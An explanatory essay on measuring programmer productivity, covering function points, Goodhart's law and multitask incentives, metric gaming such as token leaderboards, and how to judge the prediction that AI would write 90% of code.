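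Suppose a small invoicing program has ten forms for entering data, five reports and four look-up screens. It maintains records of customers, invoices and payments, and reads exchange rates that another program maintains. A rater lists these elements and grades the complexity of each as low, average or high, mainly by how many data fields it involves. Each grade has a fixed weight. The table shows the weights given by Xia, Capretz and colleagues (2007), in *A new calibration for Function Point complexity weights*, and the points for the invoicing program if every element is average.

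| Element | Low | Average | High | Number in the program | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External inputs (data coming in) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| External outputs (reports) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 25 |
| External inquiries (look-ups) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Internal logical files (data the program maintains) | 7 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 30 |
| External interface files (data another program maintains) | 5 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
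| Unadjusted function points | | | | | 118 |

The rater then scores 14 general characteristics of the system from 0 to 5, according to how much influence each one has. They include the transaction rate, the complexity of the processing and ease of installation. The adjustment factor is

0.65 + 0.01 × (sum of the 14 scores)

If the scores add up to 40, the factor is 1.05 and the program has about 124 adjusted function points. The factor can range from 0.65 to 1.35, so the adjusted count could be anywhere from 77 to 159.

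Function points solved the worst problem with lines per programmer-month, the language paradox, in which a version of a program that takes less work can score lower. A program has the same number of function points in any language, so a version that takes 12.5 months of work scores 60% higher than one that takes 20. Albrecht wanted sites to be able to adopt better languages, code generators and shared applications without hurting their productivity figures. The guideline also counts deleted functions as changed ones, so a team gets credit for removing them.

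Raters can also count function points as soon as the external design is complete, before anyone writes code, and users who know nothing about programming can check the list. By 1983, 17 IBM sites had measured 191 projects totaling 137,000 function points and 830 person-years of work, or about 165 points per person-year.

Function points had a less clear advantage as predictors of effort. *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* (Connolley, 1990) reviews the early tests. Albrecht and Gaffney compared function points, lines of code and Halstead's formulas on 24 IBM applications, and all three correlated with work hours at 0.86 or higher. In a separate set of 17 applications, function points correlated with lines of code at more than 0.94.

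Chris Kemerer, a management researcher, later tested four estimation models on 15 projects. The function point model was wrong by 103% on average, and Boehm's COCOMO, which uses lines of code, by about 600%. But function points explained 55% of the variation in effort, and the versions of COCOMO 53% to 68%. COCOMO's estimates were far too high or low, but they tracked the differences in effort between projects about as well. A company could therefore have corrected much of the error by recalibrating the model. *Specification-based software sizing*, a study of 19 systems from one software services company, found that function counts alone did not explain most of the variation in effort.

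### Whether raters agree

Unlike lines of code, which a program can count, function points require a person to decide what is a separate input and how complex it is. *Reliability of Function Points Measurement, A Field Experiment* (Kemerer, 1993) is the best-known test of whether different people reach the same total. Connolley's thesis, which Kemerer supervised at MIT, describes the design and results in detail.

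The researchers recruited members of the International Function Point Users Group, which maintains the standard counting rules. At each of 25 organisations, a coordinator chose one or two of the organisation's applications and up to four people to count them. Two used the standard rules and two used a newer variant based on a different way of describing data. They worked independently and posted their results directly to the researchers. The average application had 582 function points, and the average rater had 1.3 years of experience with the method.

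For the 29 applications that two people counted under the standard rules, the correlation between their totals was 0.93. On average, each total was 10.5% away from the mean of the pair, so the two totals differed by 21% of that mean. If the mean for the invoicing program were 118 points, one rater would have about 106 and the other about 130. Under the newer variant, which the raters knew less well, the average deviation was 17.3%.

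Raters disagreed more about the points for individual categories than about the total. Their points for interface files differed from the mean by 47.5% on average, and their points for outputs by 12.4%. Connolley suggests that many disagreements were about which category an element belonged in. If one rater calls something an inquiry and another calls it an output, both still count it, so the total changes little.

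An earlier experiment by Low and Jeffery found much worse agreement. They gave 22 experienced raters the written specifications of two small programs, and the standard deviations of the totals were 45.5% and 33.8% of the mean. The raters apparently did not all follow the same rules, which probably explains part of the difference. Connolley's raters had identical manuals and belonged to organisations that cared enough about function points to volunteer, so an ordinary company might do worse than 10.5%.

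These errors matter less in an average over many projects, provided raters are as likely to count high as low. They matter a lot to a manager who counts one project before buying a new tool and one afterwards, because disagreement between raters could easily hide a real gain of 10%. AI judges that estimate engineering effort have the same problem. Existing proposals for making counts more reproducible oversimplify the standard rules and so threaten accuracy, according to *Improving Reproducibility whilst Maintaining Accuracy in Function Point Analysis* by de Freitas, Fantinato and colleagues.

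### Weights, cost and fit

Even if all raters agreed, it would be unclear why an average file should be worth 10 points and an average input 4. Albrecht set the weights after studying 22 IBM data processing projects, and Xia and colleagues note that people still used the same values almost thirty years later. Scacchi complained that Albrecht had not explained how to determine them. The boundaries between grades are also abrupt. In an example from Xia and colleagues, three files each contain three record types. The files with 50 and 20 data fields both score 10 points, but the one with 19 scores 7.

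Symons (1988), in *Function point analysis*, identified several weaknesses in the method and proposed a partial replacement called Mark II. *Function Points AHP Verification* notes that Symons derived the new weights from development effort. Its own approach was to ask users which of two elements seemed larger, and by how much. The two approaches could give quite different results. Weights based on effort turn function points into a forecast of effort, so dividing them by actual effort mainly shows whether a project took less effort than usual. Xia and colleagues updated Albrecht's weights by training a model on a large international database of projects, which reduced the average error in effort estimates by 22%. The new weights predicted effort better, but nobody had tested whether they also measured the software's value more accurately.

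The weights also make it harder to interpret Albrecht's finding that productivity, measured in function points, tripled between 1974 and 1978 across 24 IBM projects. Scacchi offers several other explanations for the increase. The projects used different languages and changed their methods over the period. Albrecht also managed the department and had told its supervisors to collect the data, which may have encouraged them to produce programs with more function points. The gain may be real, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it is an effect of the measure.

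Counting function points also takes time, an average of 4.6 hours per count in Connolley's study. That is very little compared with the three and a half years of work that an application of average size would have taken at IBM's rate, but a line count takes seconds and a company can repeat it every day. Banker, Kauffman and colleagues called productivity measurement "discouragingly labor-intensive and expensive" and designed software to count function points automatically. The software worked only where a company kept a structured description of its application in a central store. In *Early and Quick Function Points Analysis*, Liu and Lavazza describe several simplified methods meant to make counting quicker and cheaper. The users' group has adopted one of them as its official method for early counts.

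Function points suit software that stores business records and produces reports from them, but they fit other kinds poorly. A chess program might have one average input, the opponent's move, and one average output, its reply, for a total of 9 unadjusted points. It would score 9 whether it played like a beginner or a world champion. Complex processing is one of the 14 characteristics, but raising its score from 0 to 5 adds only 0.05 to the adjustment factor, or less than half a point for this program. *Function Points COSMIC Field Trial* describes a successor intended to cover more kinds of software. Close to 40 people from eight countries helped design it, and they published its rules in 1999.

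Function points reflect the purpose of software better than lines of code do, but they require trained raters and still measure size instead of value. If a team adds two average reports to the invoicing program, the count goes up by 10 points even if nobody reads them. If a programmer then fixes a fault that made last month's totals wrong, the count stays the same, because the program still has the same forms, reports and files. Under IBM's guideline, managers were supposed to review each piece of work and leave it out of the productivity figures if its quality was unacceptable.

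## Output targets for programmers

The faults of line counts and function points described so far appear even when programmers ignore the count. For example, writing a program in assembly produces more lines per month than writing it in a higher-level language. Managers add another problem when they ask programmers to reach a target level of some measure, because programmers may change how they work to raise the number.

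### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the law as the claim that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it in order to control something. The regularity can be real, but it depends heavily on the institutions that were operating when the data were collected, and control changes those institutions.

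Suppose the teams in a company that merge the most pull requests also deliver the most features customers want. The correlation holds while programmers open pull requests because they have something worth merging. If the company sets a monthly quota, they also have a reason to open pull requests just to meet it, and the correlation may disappear.

The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. This version is stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of targeting a measure depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. It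 distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. If the measure is the number of merged pull requests, splitting one pull request into two is roughly the weak form, while skipping tests to merge more of them is the strong form.

### The two-task model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a reward can do harm even if nobody cheats. They start with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

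In a simple example, a programmer splits a 40-hour week between writing code and checking it. Writing produces one pull request every two hours, and nobody counts the checking. The week's work is worth $10 times the hours of writing times the hours of checking, so unchecked code is worth nothing. The programmer likes being careful, and the first hour of checking brings satisfaction worth about $20. This falls by $1 with each further hour until it reaches zero at the twentieth.

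Without a bonus, the programmer spends 20 hours checking and the other 20 writing. A bonus of $20 per pull request pays $10 per hour of writing, so the programmer stops checking after 10 hours, when another hour would bring less than $10 of satisfaction. With a bonus of $40 per pull request, the programmer has no reason to check.

| Bonus per pull request | Hours writing | Hours checking | Pull requests | Value of the week's work |
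|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 10 | $4,000 |
| $20 | 30 | 10 | 15 | $3,000 |
| $40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | $0 |

The larger bonus doubles the number of pull requests and makes the work worthless, although every pull request contains real code.

A bonus might also persuade people to work longer. If the $20 bonus led the programmer to write for another ten hours, the week would yield 20 pull requests and $4,000 of value. That is the same value as with no bonus, but it would take ten more hours of work and $400 in bonuses.

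Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best reward. If the worker bears no risk from errors in the measurement, it reduces to

best reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and d is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured one gains. With 20 hours on each task, B₁ and B₂ are both $200. Every extra hour of writing replaces an hour of checking, so d is 1 and the best reward is zero. If the two tasks help each other, d is negative, and a reward for one also encourages the other.

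They also prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for the measured one. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is plausible for most salaried programmers. One of their remedies is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Software teams already do this to some extent, since colleagues review each other's code. A bonus for writing code then doesn't directly tempt the reviewer to neglect the review, but the reviewer does get more code to check.

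Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, built a related model in which a customer wants a particular mix of work. Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) gives the example of a customer who wants 40% cooking and 60% cleaning. The reward system is dysfunctional if the worker departs from that ratio. Austin also mentions an employment agency whose staff interviewed job seekers. If the staff never contact employers, nobody gets a job, however hard the staff work.

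Austin also separates motivational measurement, which managers use to change behaviour, from informational measurement, which they use to learn. The same number can serve either purpose. A report that a project is three weeks late could help a manager decide when to add staff or whose salary to raise. Employees know this, so unless they have unusual trust in their managers, they act as if any number might affect their reviews. Some managers compare their metrics to the dials in a cockpit. Austin replies that for the comparison to hold, the plane would need gremlins who work the wing flaps, control the dials, and worry that the pilot may replace them.

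### From one measure to several

One of the software experts Austin interviewed was Tom DeMarco, a consultant whose 1982 book *Controlling Software Projects* begins "You can't control what you can't measure". But in the foreword to Austin's 1996 book, DeMarco and Timothy Lister wrote that they had once thought dysfunction was a rare anomaly and now thought it was the rule.

In 2009 DeMarco retracted the main message of the 1982 book. He now thought its advice had been wrong even at the time and that a project could succeed without metrics. He still saw some truth in the maxim but objected to its assumption that control is what matters most. He imagined two projects that each cost about a million dollars, one producing $1.1 million of value and the other more than $50 million. A 10% cost overrun would erase the first project's gain, but the second could cost ten times its budget and still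 be well worth doing. DeMarco concluded that tight control matters most on projects that are hardly worth starting, and that companies should choose better projects. He suggested managing the people, controlling the time and money, and having teams add the most valuable parts first so that they can deliver something whenever the manager stops the work.

This argument is about the value of control and would hold even if nobody gamed a metric. It works best for companies that can tell in advance which projects will be worth fifty times their cost. Many companies can't, and they also have to build systems such as payroll, for which cost matters a great deal.

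Other researchers kept measuring productivity but stopped relying on one number. DORA, a research programme now at Google, became known for four measures: how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how often a release causes a failure, and how quickly the team recovers. The first two measure speed and the others measure stability, so a team that rushes out careless changes should do worse on the last two. Forsgren and colleagues proposed the SPACE framework, which covers satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. They advise managers to use measures from at least three of these categories, including some from surveys of developers.

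In the two-task example, counting the faults found after release would reveal some of the checking that was skipped. This helps only if someone can measure the neglected task, and it does little for mentoring or good design. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that both frameworks also assume that people write the code.

The consulting firm McKinsey proposed a more ambitious system in August 2023. It added its own measures to DORA and SPACE, including the share of time developers spend coding and how much each person contributes to the team's list of planned work. Its best argument was that executives spend large sums on software and need to know what is slowing its development. McKinsey described a company that found its most talented developers were spending too much time on design sessions and coordination, and changed their roles so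 they could code more.

Kent Beck, who created the development method Extreme Programming, and Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, replied that most of McKinsey's own measures counted effort or output. They thought companies should look at outcomes, such as a change in what customers do, and the effect on the business, as they do with sales teams. Their best evidence was Beck's account of Facebook, where a survey of developers was useful until the company turned it into a score. Once the score was used in performance reviews, managers offered their staff good reviews in return for high survey ratings.

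Beck's story is also a warning about SPACE, because a survey can become a target too. Outcomes are a poor guide to what one programmer did in a given month. The objection from the two-task model also applies to McKinsey's example, because design sessions and coordination may have been the most valuable work those developers did.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They used logs from the AI tools to find when each developer started using them, then compared that developer's monthly pull requests before and after, relative to other developers in the same month. Their main analysis covers 564 developers, of whom 451 adopted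 AI and 113 had no recorded use.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed when the order came out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and rose further with heavier use. The researchers' main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI.

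The share of a developer's pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise after adoption. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reasons to doubt that quality suddenly collapsed, but neither measure would detect code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

Review changed much more. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs.

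| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers seem to have kept doing about the same amount of careful review while the code multiplied, rather than neglecting it to write more code, as the two-task model predicts. The share of reviews with comments, in the second row, fell to 21%, but the volume was 3.1 times as large, so there were about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before. The median reviewer still wrote about three a month, and approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. The target didn't measure any of this because it counted only merged pull requests.

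He and colleagues checked for gaming in four ways. If developers had been reacting to pressure, the count should have jumped soon after the order, including among people who didn't use AI, but it barely moved. If they had been splitting their work, pull requests should have shrunk, but the median grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Routine maintenance grew at about the same rate as pull requests overall, while features and bug fixes grew faster. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

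These results make the simplest tricks unlikely, but they don't show that the added code was worth having. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, which would hide some splitting. The researchers classified changes mainly by their titles, and AI writes tidier titles than people do. Without records from the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones. A developer who had an agent build features nobody wanted would pass all four checks. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with many new code bases and no cap on spending, so its doubling is a poor guide to what an average firm would get.

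### Targets for using AI

Other companies have set targets for the use of AI itself. According to 2025 press reports cited by He and colleagues, Shopify's chief executive told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone, and Coinbase's chief executive fired engineers who refused to use AI tools. By 2026 several firms were tracking how many tokens their staff used, and some employees had taken up "tokenmaxxing", using AI more than the work requires to raise the count.

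At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by how many AI tokens they used. Together they used 60.2 trillion in 30 days. In *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, Orosz values these tokens at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta would have paid less. Engineers at Meta told Orosz that people near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. The leaderboard closed two days after the press reported on it. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had taken it down voluntarily, and according to the notice on the page, it closed because data from the leaderboard had leaked.

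A Microsoft engineer told Orosz about dashboards that tracked tokens and the percentage of code that AI wrote. To raise the numbers, the engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, and had it prototype features only to throw them away. The engineer was fairly new and afraid of seeming to use too little AI. At Salesforce, according to another engineer, a widget on employees' computers showed the minimum they were expected to spend, recently $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. Some employees looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

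Fortune reported in May 2026 that Amazon had told employees token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. Some were using an internal agent tool to automate unnecessary tasks, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Amazon later closed its own leaderboard and announced that it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons for the closure were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

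Most of these accounts come from anonymous employees, and nobody has published an estimate of how many of the tokens were wasted. A reasonable argument for such targets is that people seldom change their habits without some incentive. In the study by He and colleagues, the heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more. A company that wants its staff to try a new tool might accept some waste for a few months, but it is a mistake to keep the target after they have tried it and treat the token count as a measure of output.

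Shopify had a token leaderboard in 2025 and seems to have avoided the worst of this. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that the company renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If an employee's spending spikes within a day, Shopify cuts off their access until they confirm that the use was deliberate. Thawar also asks the heaviest users what they are building, which would make pointless use embarrassing to explain.

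### Gaming and honest drift

The employees who had agents build things only to throw them away were gaming the measure, since they knew the work was useless. A measure can also stop reflecting what it is meant to track when everyone acts in good faith. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways a measure can diverge from its goal, of which only the adversarial kind requires anyone to game the measure.

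| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure differs from the goal, so the top scorers are partly lucky | The developer with the most pull requests this month had unusually small tasks |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Twenty a month may mean more useful work than ten, but 200 may mean that nobody reads them |
| Causal | The measure doesn't cause the goal | Teams with reliable tests merge often, but ordering a team to merge often won't fix its tests |
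| Adversarial | People exploit the measure | A developer splits one change into five |

People have less reason to game a metric when nobody's pay depends on it, but they may still have some. The Microsoft engineer was worried about job security, and Meta's leaderboard offered only status. The incentive depends on whether employees believe that someone who can affect their careers is looking at the number.

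A company's line count can rise without anyone trying to raise it, simply because its new agent writes longer code than its programmers did. The count then means something different, as a commit count does when a project starts squashing commits. This isn't strictly Goodhart's law, because nobody has put pressure on the count. Anthropic's statement that it doesn't reward engineers for lines of code is therefore some reassurance that they aren't padding their code, but it doesn't address this change in what the count means.

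Timing can help distinguish gaming from drift caused by a new tool. Gaming should begin around the time managers announce a target, and should also appear among people who haven't adopted the tool. Drift begins when people start to use the tool, but so does a real gain in productivity. To separate drift from a real gain, someone has to sample changes from before and after the tool was adopted and judge what each was worth.

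## The prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code

The best-known AI coding milestone came from an answer about jobs. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. The host asked where he stood between two visions of the future, one in which AI lets people do far more than they can now and one in which everyone sits on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei began with programming, where he thought AI was making the most progress.

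### What Amodei said

In the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", or between June and September 2025. He then said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code.

The second statement is much weaker than the first. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of rain can say that it may rain, and a dry day doesn't prove them wrong. Business Insider still led with the twelve-month version, in a report that Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes.

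Amodei's prediction was about who writes the code. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program is for, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to other people's and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as such tasks remained, although he thought AI would eventually take over those too.

Dario Amodei's prediction gives a percentage and a deadline but omits most of what someone would need to judge whether it came true. Most importantly, he didn't specify whose code he meant. He introduced the prediction with the words "what we are finding", which some readers took as a sign that he was describing Anthropic, but the question he was answering was about employment in general. He also didn't say whether he meant merged code or everything that AI generates, or whether the 90% referred to lines of code or to their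 value. Those two shares would differ greatly if AI writes the routine parts. He didn't explain how to count a line that AI drafts and a person corrects, or say who would decide whether the prediction had come true. If he meant Anthropic's code, his own company held the records.

### Whether it came true

When the six months ran out in September 2025, The Information, a technology news site, asked the chatbot Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, it estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, the version of a program that its users run. The estimate is weak evidence because it is a chatbot's summary of surveys with different questions. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs an AI startup, told the site that AI might well write or first draft 90% of front-end code, which controls what users see,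 but he thought the share was much lower for the code that runs behind the interface.

Amodei judged the prediction by Anthropic's code. That September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of it, and that people thought he was wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly.

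The qualification makes a large difference. If the teams where AI wrote 90% of the code merged 30% of the company's lines, and AI wrote an average of 33% of the other teams' code, the company-wide figure would be 50%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, arrived at about that number.

Greenblatt took the prediction to be about Anthropic, which he considered the charitable reading, and about code that employees merge. He excluded code that models produce during their own training and anything better described as training data. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the kind of thing an employee might have written. By this definition, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code in October 2025. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if single-use scripts were also counted.

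Some of his evidence came from private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it. But the estimate fits the figures Anthropic published later. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The share was above 80% in May 2026.

Greenblatt also estimated how badly the prediction had missed. He interpreted "three to six months" as a central estimate of about four and a half months, with a 65% chance of success within six, which left a 35% chance of a miss. A forecaster who had given a miss a 70% chance would have put twice as much probability on the outcome, an advantage of one bit. This is a small advantage, equal to that of someone who correctly predicted a coin toss with certainty over someone who gave each side 50%. Greenblatt, who had expected a miss, thought his own advantage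 would have been slightly more than one bit. He guessed that the milestone would take 9 to 15 months.

People in a LessWrong thread, *Dario Amodei*, also disagreed about which code to count. An evaluator opened the thread by judging the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and said that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. One commenter agreed that lines are a bad measure of productivity but called them a natural measure of the amount of code. The evaluator answered that counting every line in the world would be uninteresting, because anyone can write a script that generates huge numbers of them, but considered code merged at big technology companies more relevant and expected AI's share of it to be below 90%.

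Another reply in the thread doubted that choosing Anthropic was charitable. The commenter argued that AI should write the largest share of code at companies doing routine work, with a lot of standard code and small variations on familiar patterns, and a smaller share at companies creating something new. The commenter conceded that Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product and can do so more easily than anyone else. The argument is plausible, and some web design firm may have passed 90% before Anthropic did. But survey estimates for the whole industry in 2025 are below 50%, so Greenblatt's choice did favour Amodei.

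In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, pressed Amodei on the difference between lines of code and productivity. Amodei now described the prediction as one about lines. He maintained that it had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers, but called it "a very weak criterion" that people had mistaken for a claim about jobs. He then listed harder milestones:

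1. AI writes 100% of the code.
2. AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing features, setting up computers and writing memos.
3. AI does 100% of the tasks that engineers do today.
4. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

On this list, a 90% share of code is far from replacing programmers. Even at the third stage, Amodei expects engineers to have new, higher-level work, such as managing the AI. But he didn't specify that he meant lines of code until eleven months after the prediction, and even then he didn't say which lines he was counting.

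The prediction is most naturally read as saying that AI would write 90% of merged lines, either at Anthropic or across the industry. Read that way, it missed its deadline. It was more wrong about timing than direction, since AI's share rose very quickly, from a few percent to about half in eight months. John Gruber of Daring Fireball had made a note to revisit the prediction after a year, expecting to laugh at it. In March 2026 he decided that Amodei hadn't been exactly right, but that his main mistake was putting it too glibly.

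### Published shares of AI code

Figures for the same company can differ widely. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI had produced all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic. A company spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% for the company overall and about 90% for Claude Code's own code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By June Cherny was telling Fortune (2026) that Claude Code had written 100% of its own code.

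The company's figure for May 2026 is better defined. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "more than 80%" is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. According to the footnote, the lower figure is conservative because the company's attribution system has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated automatically.

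Whether the company has reached 90% could depend on these details. Suppose Anthropic merges 100 lines and its system credits 82 of them to Claude. Of the other 18, Claude wrote 3, a conventional code generator produced 5 and people typed 10. The recorded share is 82%, but Claude's true share is 85%. If the company excludes the generator's 5 lines, Claude's share rises to 85 of 95, or 89%. The real sizes of these corrections aren't public, so it's unclear whether Claude's share of merged code had passed 90% by May 2026.

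Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives Google's figures for the AI-generated share of its new code as 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was describing code that AI generates and engineers approve. This description doesn't specify how much of the code engineers changed before approving it.

Surveys depend on programmers' or managers' own estimates. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey by Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code. On average, 979 respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. They expected 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. Everyone in the survey had used AI at work in the past year, so the average for all programmers was probably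 lower.

In a survey of 200 American technology managers commissioned by New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools, two thirds put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%. The respondents worked at larger companies that already used AI for software engineering, and the question included code that AI had "significantly refactored" (reorganised without changing what it does). The lowest recent figure comes from a study in *Science*, cited by Nolan, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions by American programmers on GitHub.

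| AI code share | Population | Counting rule | Attribution rule | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50%, October 2025 | Anthropic | Merged lines | Not stated | Outside researcher, partly from private conversations |
| More than 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic | Lines merged to production | Lines that the company can trace to Claude | Company records |
| 90% or more, by mid-2026 | Anthropic | All code, including scripts and experiments | Not stated | Estimates by company leaders |
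| 75%, April 2026 | Google | New code | AI generated it and engineers approved it | Chief executive |
| 42%, for 2025 | 979 people who use AI at work | Code they committed or contributed | AI generated or significantly assisted it | Their own estimates |
| 51% to 75%, June 2026 | Larger US companies that use AI | Weekly code output | AI generated or significantly refactored it | Estimates by 67% of 200 managers |
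| 29%, January 2026 | US programmers on GitHub | Python functions | Researchers identified it as AI-written | Academic study |

Most of these figures are compatible because they measure different things. One programmer's work in a week could yield several of them. Suppose the programmer merges 1,000 lines, of which an agent wrote 500. The agent also writes 4,000 lines of scripts for plotting results, which the programmer runs once and deletes. AI wrote 50% of the merged lines, but 4,500 of the 5,000 lines overall, or 90%. These percentages match Greenblatt's two estimates for Anthropic. If AI also helped significantly with 200 of the other 500 merged lines, it generated or assisted with 70% of the merged code.

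For the same reason, averaging the figures in the table wouldn't produce a share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes points out. The figures of 75% at Google and more than 80% at Anthropic also don't show that Anthropic relies more on AI, because a difference in counting rules could explain a gap that small.

Cherny's and the spokesperson's figures are harder to reconcile, since both are for Anthropic as a whole in the same month. The spokesperson's range is more believable because it fits the company's records from four months later, while "pretty much 100%" would mean the share then fell or Cherny was counting something else.

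### What a 90% share means for productivity

The share has a simple formula:

AI code share = AI lines / (AI lines + handwritten lines)

A team that usually writes 1,000 lines of code by hand can reach 90% AI-written code in two ways. It can write the same 1,000 lines and have an agent add 9,000 throwaway lines, or it can delegate 900 of its usual lines to the agent and write the other 100 by hand. People write as much code as before in the first case and a tenth as much in the second, where the time they save depends on how long those 900 lines used to take and how long it takes to check the agent's work.

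Suppose the team usually spends 40 hours on a feature, 20 of them writing its 1,000 lines of code and 20 on design, meetings and review. Instructing the agent and checking its code takes two hours unless a different figure appears in the table.

| How the team works | AI code share | Hours for the feature | Productivity compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes everything by hand | 0% | 40 | 1.00 |
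| Writes everything by hand and adds 9,000 throwaway lines | 90% | 42 | 0.95 |
| Delegates the 900 easiest lines, which used to take 6 hours | 90% | 36 | 1.11 |
| Delegates 900 typical lines, which used to take 18 hours | 90% | 24 | 1.67 |
| Delegates the same 900 typical lines, but checking takes 18 hours | 90% | 40 | 1.00 |

The share is 90% in each of the last four rows, while productivity ranges from slightly lower than before to two thirds higher. Even if AI wrote every line and nobody had to check them, the feature would still take 20 hours, so productivity could at most double. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. For a larger gain, AI would also have to speed up the design, meetings and review.

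Greenblatt guessed that having AI write 90% of Anthropic's code would make its engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes code of very low value so easy to produce that people produce much more of it. This raises AI's share of the code but adds little useful output. Anthropic's staff also have reasons to use AI where it doesn't save time, such as learning to use it well and testing their own product.

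A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that this shouldn't apply to merged code, because developers at good companies have to make sure it meets a high standard. The reader would have been surprised by less than a fourfold gain. Review keeps out most throwaway scripts, but it may let through code that is longer than necessary or barely worth having. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, lists both among the reasons why counts of Anthropic's code may overstate the company's productivity. A fourfold gain would also mean finishing the 40-hour feature in 10 hours. Even if writing the code took no time, the team would have to at least halve the 20 hours it spends on other work.

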